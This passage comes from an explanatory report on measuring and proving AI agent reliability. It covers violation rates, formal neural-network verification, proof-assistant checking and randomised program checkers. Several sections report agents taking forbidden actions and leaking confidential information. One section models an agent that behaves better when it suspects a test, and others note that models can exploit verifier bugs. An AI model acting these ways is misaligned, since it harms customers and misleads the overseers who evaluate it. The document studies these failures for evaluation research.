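As the probability of tool failure rose from 0 to 60%, pass@3 barely changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. The agents usually still succeeded in at least one of three runs, but they succeeded in all three much less often. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in the main experiment, dropped from about 71% to 56.5% on pass^3, while its pass@3 fell by only about four points. A tester who reported only pass@3 would have concluded that unreliable tools hardly mattered.

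The newer Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested without tool failures, scored higher than Opus 4.6 on both measures, but the gap between the measures widened. Pass@3 rose from 80.8% to 91.3%, while pass^3 rose from 70.8% to 75.2%.

### Prohibitions as rates

The rule "never issue a refund above the limit" applies to every conversation, but a tester can only measure how often an agent breaks it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models followed the behaviour rules published by their own developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now long superseded, followed Anthropic's rules in 84% of cases on average. The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the model broke the rules in ordinary use.

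*CoworkerBench* reports that GPT-6 Astra failed 23.7% of the "must not" checks and GPT-6.2 Astra failed 14.2%, a relative fall of 40%. This may exaggerate the improvement, because GPT-6 Astra was one of the four models whose failures helped decide which tasks to keep. The rate also depends on whether the tester counts checks or workdays. GPT-6.2 Astra did something forbidden in 54 of its 292 graded workdays, or 18%, because a single day can contain several prohibitions.

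Agents seem to find it harder to avoid forbidden actions than to take required ones. Across nine models, more reasoning effort reduced failures on "must do" checks by 30% but on "must not" checks by only 10%. General capability also poorly predicted whether a model would keep information confidential. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models' pass rates with a broad capability index and found a correlation of only 0.30 for the 36 confidentiality checks, against 0.87 for all other checks. A common failure was revealing a secret in the wording of a refusal to share it.

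The accuracy of a measured violation rate depends on how reliably the grader detects violations. Ye and colleagues defined 125 forbidden actions as exact rules that a program could check against the services' logs, and a single match reduced the task's score to zero. Across five models, these checks found 27 violations. A language model that read the full transcript and the grading code missed 12 of them, and it missed the same 12 when it also had the logs. If a grader misses violations at that rate, the true number is about 1.8 times the reported one.

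A grader may also judge by a different rule from the one the checks test. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether the agent had handled each workday well, without showing them the checks. The models answered "yes" in all 30 readings of the two days when GPT-6.2 Astra made the unapproved offer to the advertiser.

A large fall in a violation rate is real progress. If a shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and its rate of forbidden refunds falls from 1% to 0.01%, it makes about one forbidden refund a day instead of 100. But a customer who finds wording that still triggers a forbidden refund can use it repeatedly.

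### What repeated runs leave untested

Running the same task again reveals little about other tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet model five times on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. Even so, 78% of the variation in scores was between tasks, not between runs of the same task. These 435 runs therefore provide about as much evidence about new tasks as one run on each of 106 tasks would, using the correction described earlier for families of related prompts. Repetition is the right way to measure consistency, but a tester who wants to know about new inputs should devote more of the runs to new tasks and rewordings.

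A small change in the environment can also expose a flaw that repeated runs would not reveal. In one *Claw-Eval* task, the agent receives an email request to notify "Manager Zhang", and the contact list contains three people named Zhang. Nine of 14 models scored zero on all three runs because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking which was meant. If the list had contained only one Zhang, no number of repeats would have exposed the flaw. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend building benchmarks that can vary their data formats, tools and faults, and retesting agents regularly as the real environment changes.

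Severe acts may be too rare to appear in a few hundred runs, but near misses can provide more evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting forbidden actions the agent attempted but other software blocked, and the severity of its errors. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which prevents a developer from choosing a threshold the agent has already met.

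Repeating a test can't correct for an agent that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, because every repeat may contain the same clue. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary conversations but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 90% of test runs. The tester will measure a violation rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in use. More runs will make the estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. To find the true rate, the tester needs test conditions that the agent can't distinguish from real use, or carefully graded records of real use.

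## When can a model itself be proved correct?

A mathematical proof about a model's weights holds whether or not the model can detect that it is being tested. Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. Researchers can reason about that formula for a whole set of inputs at once, as algebra shows that $x^2+1$ is positive for every real number $x$ without trying any of them. This approach, called formal verification, has produced exact certificates for small networks with precise specifications.

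### Bounding the output for many inputs at once

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Each unit in the network gets a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value, and simple rules carry these limits from layer to layer. If every input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the weighted sum $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + c$ satisfies

$$\sum_{w_i>0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i u_i + c \;\le\; z \;\le\; \sum_{w_i>0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i l_i + c.$$

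Many networks then apply the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with 0. The method updates the limits by applying ReLU to each of them.

Consider a network with two ReLU units that computes the distance between two numbers:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose that $a$ lies between 6 and 8 and $b$ between 1 and 2. Then $a-b$ lies between 4 and 7, and so does $h_1$. Since $b-a$ is always negative, $h_2$ is 0. This proves that the output lies between 4 and 7 for all of the infinitely many pairs in this range, without running the network on any of them.

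The method can also fail to prove a true statement. If both numbers can be anything from 0 to 10, the distance never exceeds 10. But interval propagation gives each unit a range from 0 to 10, so its upper limit for the output is 20. This limit is valid but too loose, because it allows both units to be large at once, although one of them is always 0. In a deep network, this looseness can grow from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason, but adds that they work well in practice.

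Keeping track of how the units depend on the inputs gives tighter limits. Write $d = a-b$, which lies between $-10$ and 10. On this range, the graph of $\max(0,d)$ never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, and the same is true of $\max(0,-d)$. Hence

$$h_1 \le \frac{d+10}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{10-d}{2}, \qquad y \le \frac{d+10}{2} + \frac{10-d}{2} = 10.$$

The two occurrences of $d$ cancel, which proves the specification. The best current verifiers use linear bounds of this kind.

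### Exact solvers and their cost

Linear bounds are still too loose for many networks, so a verifier can split the problem into cases. In the example, either $a \ge b$, so $h_2 = 0$ and $y = a-b$, or $a < b$, so $h_1 = 0$ and $y = b-a$. In each case the network is a linear formula, whose largest value is easy to find. Splitting on every ReLU unit whose sign is uncertain always produces a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

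The number of cases can double with each uncertain unit. A network with 300 such units could have $2^{300}$ cases, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Branch-and-bound solvers avoid most of them by computing bounds after each split and dropping any case that the bounds settle. Mixed-integer programming instead represents each uncertain unit by a yes-or-no variable and uses a general optimisation solver. The problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

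In practice, solvers have improved greatly. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 units each. Checking one property of one network originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each.

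### What current verifiers can handle

In this annual competition, each tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit, and has to prove the specification or find a counterexample. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. Its results show the range of networks involved:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
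| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier for 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its specifications let only a single pixel change. The vision Transformers have two or three layers and are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 questions undecided. Each question was whether an image's classification stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers counted ten of its results on other benchmarks as incorrect. This benchmark is also poor at exposing false proofs because its designers removed most questions with counterexamples.

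Most specifications in the competition cover only a small region around one example. But the specifications for one set of control-system networks cover every state the system can be in. These networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Three tools proved six of their 12 specifications and refuted the other six.

The only text benchmark shows that verification is far from handling a chatbot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variations, such as typing errors and paraphrases, and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

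A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 13 million times as large as the vision Transformers. It would also need a specification covering far more than tiny changes to one input.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it only runs them. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the most common answer has a probability $p$ above one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer to every input within a distance of

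$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, such as the pixel values of two images.

To derive the formula, consider moving the input by a distance $r$. Among all classifiers with the same $p$, the one whose probability falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier the probability falls to

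$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$.

The tester has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The radius is then about $3.8\sigma$. Doubling the radius would take about 500 trillion copies, all with the same answer. More noise also increases the radius for a given $p$, but it makes the inputs harder to classify.

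The certificate covers infinitely many inputs near one example, with high confidence. It shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Researchers usually summarise a classifier's overall performance by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a radius of at least some chosen size. This figure combines a guarantee for every small change to an input with an average over inputs. If 60% of 500 random test images pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 6 percentage points for new images from the same distribution.

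Researchers also report certified accuracy for networks verified with bounds and case splitting. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that was right on 83.5% of 10,000 test images. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier proved that the answer would stay right even if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Another 6.6% of the checks ran out of time.

Stability is often the wrong property to prove for a rule-like capability. On the comparison task, the correct answer is "yes" for (7, 7) and "no" for (7, 8). A proof that a model's answer is the same throughout a region containing both pairs would show that the model breaks the rule.

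### Shorter proofs from a model's mechanism

Understanding how a network works can reduce the computation needed to prove something about all of its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 one-layer Transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

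They found that the models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy whatever they attend to. They used this to design proofs that need far less computation than running the models on every input. The figures below are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3% |
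| Use all of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row reduces long sequences to simpler ones. Gross and colleagues showed that a model of this design is right on a sequence if it is right on certain related sequences, which keep the same largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value from the original. The proof therefore only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers. With a vocabulary of $v$ numbers, the work grows like $v^3$, compared with $v^5$ for running every input.

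The result is a bound on average accuracy for uniformly random inputs, and it has no statistical confidence level because it involves no sampling. An accuracy bound of 95.3% means that the proof does not cover the other 4.7% of inputs, though the model may still be correct on them.

The shortest proofs lose so much accuracy because the explanation of the mechanism is incomplete. The remaining parts of the model have little effect in practice, but the proof has to cover the most harmful way they could combine. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately and then bounded the error of their product, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later studies that use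 the method, and presents it mainly as a way to judge explanations, since an accurate explanation should yield a tight bound and a simple one should yield a short proof.

### Networks written from a specification

A network is much easier to verify if its author chose the weights with a clear purpose. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, had a language model write small networks directly. It received a plain-language specification and wrote a Python program that set every weight, without training data or gradient descent. The researchers then certified 12 of the 15 networks as exact on every input in a stated domain. Five examples show how the proofs cover so many inputs:

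| Task | Certified domain | How the proof covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | Every date from 1600 to 2399 | Runs every date |
| Internet routing | All $2^{32}$ addresses | Runs all patterns of the 20 digits that affect the answer |
| Card-number checksum | All $10^{16}$ numbers with 16 digits | Follows all possible running totals |
| Checking a completed Sudoku | All $9^{81}$ filled grids | Compares the weights with a template proved correct |
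| Shortest paths | Every graph with whole-number edge lengths from 1 to 5, for distances up to 4,096 | Checks one update step, then uses induction |

The card-number rule doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A number is valid if the total is a multiple of ten. Each of the 16 digits contributes between 0 and 9, so there are 145 possible totals, from 0 to 144. Because the network treats two numbers with the same total identically, the proof goes through the positions one at a time, records which totals are possible, and checks the network's final answer for each total. This took about a tenth of a second.

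The shortest-path network stores a closeness score for every point in the graph. The score is 4,096 minus the shortest distance found so far from the starting point, or 0 if that would be negative. In each round, the network compares each point's score with each neighbour's score minus the length of the connecting edge, and keeps the largest value. The researchers checked this update on all 17 million pairs of values that could arise. If the scores are right for all routes with up to $t$ edges, one more update makes them right for all routes with up to $t+1$, so the proof covers graphs of any size.

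It also gives the exact point where the network stops working. Scores cannot fall below 0, so the network outputs 4,096 for any distance above 4,096. On a chain of edges of length 5, it should first fail at the 820th edge, where the true distance is 4,100. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted this failure before running the test, and the test confirmed it. The network had passed every earlier test on graphs with up to 200 points, but the edges in those graphs had length at most 5, so no distance could exceed 995.

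The theorems about exponentially large certificate sets concern testers who see only a model's answers, so they don't rule out these results. These proofs also use the weights, where an extra unit that detects one trigger input would be visible. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they changed single weights to create faults. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact, while the certificates classified every change correctly.

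Of the three networks without an exact certificate, one calculates income tax to within 1.90 dollars, and the other two handle noisy signals for which no answer is certain to be right. The day-of-week network passed only after the correction of one constant, which its author had written as 4 instead of 5. The error made the weekday wrong by one for every date.

The researchers then generated 30 new specifications for check digits, routing tables, calendars and invented tax schedules, and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. They certified 25 of the first submissions as exact. In one run, the other five, all tax schedules, were within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole dollar up to two million.

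None of the certified networks is a Transformer, and every proof needs a precise specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network can be certified against an outdated tax schedule as easily as against a current one. They consider an ordinary program simpler when someone only needs to apply a rule. A certified network is useful where the system requires a network, for example on a chip that runs only neural networks.

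### Arithmetic precision and the edge of the domain

A proof about a network's formula can fail for the network that actually runs, because computers round numbers. A single unit can compare two 32-bit numbers by adding the weighted digits of $a$ and subtracting those of $b$. Float32, a common number format for neural networks, represents every whole number exactly only up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. Let $a$ be 16,777,216 and $b$ be 16,777,217. The correct answer to "is $a$ at least as large as $b$?" is "no", and the unit has to calculate

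$$16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216 - 1.$$

If the computer combines the two large terms first, it gets $-1$ and answers "no". If it combines the last two terms first, it gets $-16{,}777{,}217$, which it rounds to $-16{,}777{,}216$. The total is then 0, so it answers "yes". A model with the same weights can therefore follow the rule or break it depending on the order of the additions, which can vary between machines.

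Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this problem cannot occur when all the terms entering a unit are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to at most $2^{24}$. Every partial sum is then exact, whatever the order. The same holds if all the terms are multiples of one small binary fraction, such as 1/16, and their absolute values add up to at most $2^{24}$ of those fractions. Running such a network on every input in float32 is therefore a proof for any order of addition. For networks with weights such as 0.01, which have no exact binary form, they instead bound the total error. Their network for reading Roman numerals is off by at most 0.0088 before it rounds to the nearest whole number, far less than the 0.5 needed to change the answer.

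The certificate applies only to the number format used in its proof. In 16-bit float16, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart, so the shortest-path network can't store $4{,}096 - 5 = 4{,}091$. On the chain of length-5 edges, it is wrong from the first edge.

General-purpose verifiers face the same difficulty, because many of them treat arithmetic as exact. Before the 2026 competition, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. They now check each counterexample by running the network in one fixed version of the software, although very close cases can still depend on the version chosen. Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner.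 The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Outside the certified domain, a network usually gives no sign that anything is wrong. The day-of-week network returns a weekday even for a date that doesn't exist, and the tax network's errors grow for incomes above two million dollars. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore list a simple check to run alongside each network that needs one, such as rejecting invalid dates. For the shortest-path network, the check flags any answer of exactly 4,096.

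### From a trained network to a proved automaton

Unlike the networks in *Spec2Weights*, which were never trained, those in *Differentiable Exact Learning* were trained first and then proved correct. Papazov and colleagues used small controllers that work on an unlimited grid, like a pupil doing long addition on squared paper. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in one square, writes a symbol there and moves to another square. The researchers trained it on records of an expert program doing the same task, which showed what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state.

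The training examples had at most 3 digits per number for addition and 5 for multiplication. Several of the trained controllers then handled numbers of up to 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, the longest tested. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of nines takes about 50 million steps, and successful decimal controllers performed every step correctly. For binary addition, 25 training examples were enough. Some training runs failed, and results varied with settings such as the learning rate.

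Even these tests don't prove that a controller is correct for longer numbers. The researchers constructed a faulty binary addition controller with 14 states, only three more than the expert program. It behaves exactly like the expert on all numbers of up to 3 digits but stops too early on some longer ones.

Longer tests cannot solve the problem in general. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, from the descriptions of any two such controllers, how long the test inputs must be to settle whether the two always agree. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop.

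For any program, we can build two controllers that take an input of length $n$ and run the program for $n$ steps, using the grid as memory. The first then always writes 0. The second writes 1 if the program has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. The two controllers agree on every input exactly when the program never stops. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient test length, running both controllers on all inputs up to that length would show whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

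The W-method avoids this obstacle because it applies to machines whose entire memory is a finite number of states, whereas the grid controllers also have unlimited paper. But the result only rules out a method that works for every pair of controllers, so a proof about one particular controller is still possible.

Papazov and colleagues found such proofs by extracting a finite automaton from each trained controller. They ran the controller on random inputs, recorded its internal activations and grouped nearby ones into states. If the same symbol led from one state to two others that could not be merged, they started again with a stricter definition of "nearby". Another type of controller assigns probabilities to its possible next states. They trained it further until nearly all the probability was on one next state, then kept only that one.

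They then matched the states of each automaton to the stages of the expert's method, such as carrying a 1. GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that every permitted step preserves this match and produces the same action as the expert, so by induction the automaton and the expert agree on inputs of any length. The researchers verified the arguments, and a program checked the finite lists of transitions. The eight proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and a universal controller that can run any program written on the grid.

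The proofs apply to the extracted automata. They also apply to the original neural controller only if it always behaves like its automaton, which the researchers assume on the basis of experiments. For controllers with grouped activations, the assumption is that every future run will fit the extracted states and transitions. In one example, the automaton stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which is encouraging but does not prove the assumption.

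For the controllers that use probabilities, the assumption is that the internal state stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the automaton's state on every valid input, however long the run. Let $\mu$ be the smallest lead in score that the correct action ever has over its rivals when the state matches exactly, and let $\rho$ be the largest rounding error in a score. The controller then always chooses the correct action if

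$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

The deviation can reduce the lead by at most $\varepsilon$, and rounding can lower the correct score by $\rho$ and raise a rival's score by $\rho$. A user who doesn't want to rely on either assumption can run the automaton instead of the neural controller.

### What blocks the same approach for open-ended language

Scale is the most obvious obstacle. Linear bounds loosen as a network gets deeper, the number of cases can double with each uncertain unit, and proofs based on a model's mechanism must also cover every part that nobody understands. The small proofs in *Spec2Weights* were possible because the weights were simple and only a few internal states could occur. Training doesn't give a language model either of these properties. Many language models also run in 16-bit or lower precision, where rounding is coarser than in float32.

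Even unlimited computing power would not supply the missing specifications. Nobody has a formula that separates harmful from harmless advice in every possible conversation. The sentence-classifier benchmark had to replace the meaning of a sentence with a box of numbers, and a proof about that box could be valid even if the classifier fails on an ordinary rewording.

There are far too many possible prompts to check one by one, so a proof has to rely on structure that many of them share. An agent that can write files and read them later has the same kind of expandable memory as a grid controller, so no general method can calculate a sufficient test length for it. The agent's behaviour also depends on websites, tools and people, so a proof about the whole system's behaviour would need assumptions about them too.

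Verification is more realistic for small parts of such a system. Ladner and colleagues mention using a verified classifier to screen requests before they reach a larger model. A proof about the classifier would guarantee which inputs it blocks, but not how the larger model responds to the rest. If a task has a precise specification, a proof assistant or another program can check each answer without any proof about the model.

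## Can the answer be checked instead of the model?

A developer can check each of a model's answers and release only those that pass, without certifying the model. If a model outputs 97 × 83 as a factorisation of 8,051, multiplying the two numbers confirms it. This check is valid however the model found the factors and however often it fails on other numbers. A procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer against a specification is called a verifier. The guarantee depends on the verifier rather than the model.

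### Soundness and coverage

A verifier $V$ receives an input $x$ and a proposed answer $y$. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer:

$$\text{for all } x \text{ and } y:\quad V(x,y) = \text{accept} \;\Longrightarrow\; y \text{ is correct for } x.$$

Coverage is the probability, on a stated input distribution, that the model produces a correct answer and the verifier accepts it. With a sound verifier and 90% coverage, users get a correct answer nine times in ten on average and no answer otherwise. Because soundness is a worst-case property, a distribution shift may reduce coverage to zero but can't cause the system to release a wrong answer.

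*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines soundness this way, over every problem and every possible solution. The definition excludes the model's accuracy, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give correct, checkable proofs for others.

A low average rate of false acceptance is a much weaker property. Suppose a verifier accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, and a model submits 1,000 independent wrong answers to a problem with no solution. The verifier then accepts at least one with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, about 63%. Training the model to pass the verifier can make this worse, because it rewards errors the verifier misses. The certificates for learned judges described earlier have this weakness because they bound only average error.

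Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Checking also has to be easier or more trustworthy than finding the answer. On the comparison task, checking whether 7 is at least as large as 7 takes as much work as answering the question, so a verifier would replace the model.

### Proof assistants

Mathematical proofs are often hard to find and easy to check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A part of the software called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

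On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns problems with many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture says it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which nearly all the constraints can hold together from problems in which hardly any can. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), this implies that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would be acceptable.

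The proof came with a Lean version. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs OpenAI released alongside this one. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. The check by Lean's kernel doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the argument.

Formal checking covered only part of the release. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Three of the papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a note quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026).

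Checking can also take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The Xena post reports that an ordinary machine ran out of memory while compiling it, and that the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Errors in the verifier

A kernel is a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check certain parameters in one kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example.

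An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the proof, because Kumar's version of nanoda was a week old and contained an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had searched Lean's kernel for further mistakes and found several, all of which nanoda caught. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, though, and not from a proof that somebody believed.

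Two checkers help only if they don't share a weakness. The Collatz proof needed a different bug in each checker, which would be unlikely in a randomly chosen proof, but a model that searches for any proof the software will accept may find such a combination.

### Programs with proofs

A proof assistant can also check a program once for all inputs, so each answer need not be checked. A language model could write a one-line program for the comparison task and a short proof that the program returns "yes" exactly when $a \ge b$. If the proof assistant's kernel accepts the proof, the program is correct for all $2^{64}$ pairs of 32-bit numbers, even if the model itself is unreliable at comparing numbers.

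Lean now includes a much larger example, a new kernel called con-leche, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Under heavy supervision by the engineer Joachim Breitner, Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and proved that everything the kernel accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction. This proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". The kernel is also fast enough for practical use, checking the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

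The guarantee still assumes that set theory is consistent, that Lean's original kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche, and that the compiler and other software used to run con-leche work correctly. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to have exactly the same fault.

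A proof about a program covers only what its specification requires. If the specification for a refund program is "never pay more than the limit", a program that refuses every request satisfies it. Adding "pay every request that the policy allows" rules out that program, but someone then has to formalise the whole policy.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a model's output. Before the model chooses each token, a program removes every token that could not lead to a valid output under a fixed grammar. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that this reliably enforces structure.

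Restricting the format of the output is enough to enforce some rules. If the grammar for a refund form allows only amounts from 0 to 100 dollars, no customer can find wording that leads the agent to enter 101. But the agent can still pay 100 dollars to a customer who is owed 20, or pay 60 dollars twice for the same order, because whether a payment is justified depends on facts outside the form.

Forcing an answer into the right format can also hide a sign that its content may be wrong. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues found that badly formatted answers were more likely to have wrong content, so they discarded them and asked again instead of repairing the format.

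### Checking a program on one input

In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of program checking. A checker for a function $f$ receives a program $P$ and an input $x$, and may also run $P$ on other inputs. If $P$ is correct on every input, the checker should accept. If $P(x)$ is wrong, it should report a fault with high probability, whatever $P$ does on other inputs. The checker must also be substantially faster than computing $f$, so that it cannot work out the answer itself. Acceptance certifies only the answer $P(x)$, so $P$ may still be wrong on other inputs.

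Matrix multiplication has a particularly simple check, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose that a program claims that $C = AB$, where all three are $n \times n$ matrices. The checker picks a vector $r$ whose entries are randomly 0 or 1, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

A randomised test can check whether $C$ is the product of two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ by drawing a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. A correct $C$ always passes. If $C$ is wrong, some row of $AB - C$ has a non-zero entry. Once the other entries of $r$ are fixed, at most one of the two values for the entry of $r$ that multiplies this non-zero entry can make the row's product with $r$ zero, so the test catches the error at least half the time. Twenty independent tests all miss it with probability at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Each test takes on the order of $n^2$ operations,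 compared with $n^3$ for the usual way of multiplying.

This bound holds for every $A$, $B$ and $C$, even if an opponent chose them. The only randomness is in the checker's choice of $r$, so the method assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs. But the program must fix $C$ before it receives $r$, because a wrong matrix that passes the check is easy to construct once $r$ is known. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) applies similar exchanges of random questions and answers to other matrix problems.

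### From average accuracy to every input

For some functions, a program that is usually right can produce an answer that is almost certainly right on any chosen input. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld called this self-correction. Take the function

$$f(x) = ax \bmod N,$$

and suppose that a program $P$ computes it wrongly on 1% of the inputs from 0 to $N-1$. To find $f(x)$, choose $r$ uniformly at random from the same range and calculate

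$$P(x+r) - P(r) \pmod N.$$

If both values are correct, the result is $a(x+r) - ar = ax$, as required. Because $r$ is uniformly random, $x+r$ modulo $N$ is too, whatever $x$ is. Each call therefore errs with probability 1%, and by the union bound the result is wrong with probability at most 2%.

Now repeat this with 11 independent values of $r$ and take the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least six trials err, which has probability at most

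$$\sum_{j=6}^{11} \binom{11}{j}\, 0.02^{\,j}\, 0.98^{\,11-j} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-8}.$$

That is less than 3 in 100 million for every $x$, including the inputs on which $P$ is always wrong. Randomising the input makes the errors for any given $x$ vary from run to run, so voting can remove them.

The 1% must be the error rate on uniformly random inputs, and the program must not change its answers in response to earlier calls. Random tests against a trusted source can establish the error rate at a stated confidence. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to test such a program without needing trusted answers for most inputs, by checking that $P(x) + P(y) = P(x+y)$ for random pairs. A program that passes nearly all of these checks agrees with some function $cx \bmod N$ on almost all inputs, and the tester must then confirm that $c$ is $a$.

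Multiplication modulo $N$ has a similar structure. With random $r$ and $s$,

$$xy = (x+r)(y+s) - (x+r)s - r(y+s) + rs.$$

Each of the four products on the right involves a uniformly random pair, so a 1% error rate gives each trial at most a 4% chance of error. The majority answer from 11 trials then has less than a two-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

The comparison task shows how the method can fail. Adding the same random number to both $a$ and $b$ preserves the answer (as long as neither number overflows), but it also preserves the difference between them. If $a = b$, every shifted pair is also equal, so the "strictly larger" model is wrong on all of them. Self-correction works only if the answer for any input can be calculated from the answers for inputs that each look random on their own. No such structure is known for questions like whether a customer deserves a refund.

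### Models that prove their answers

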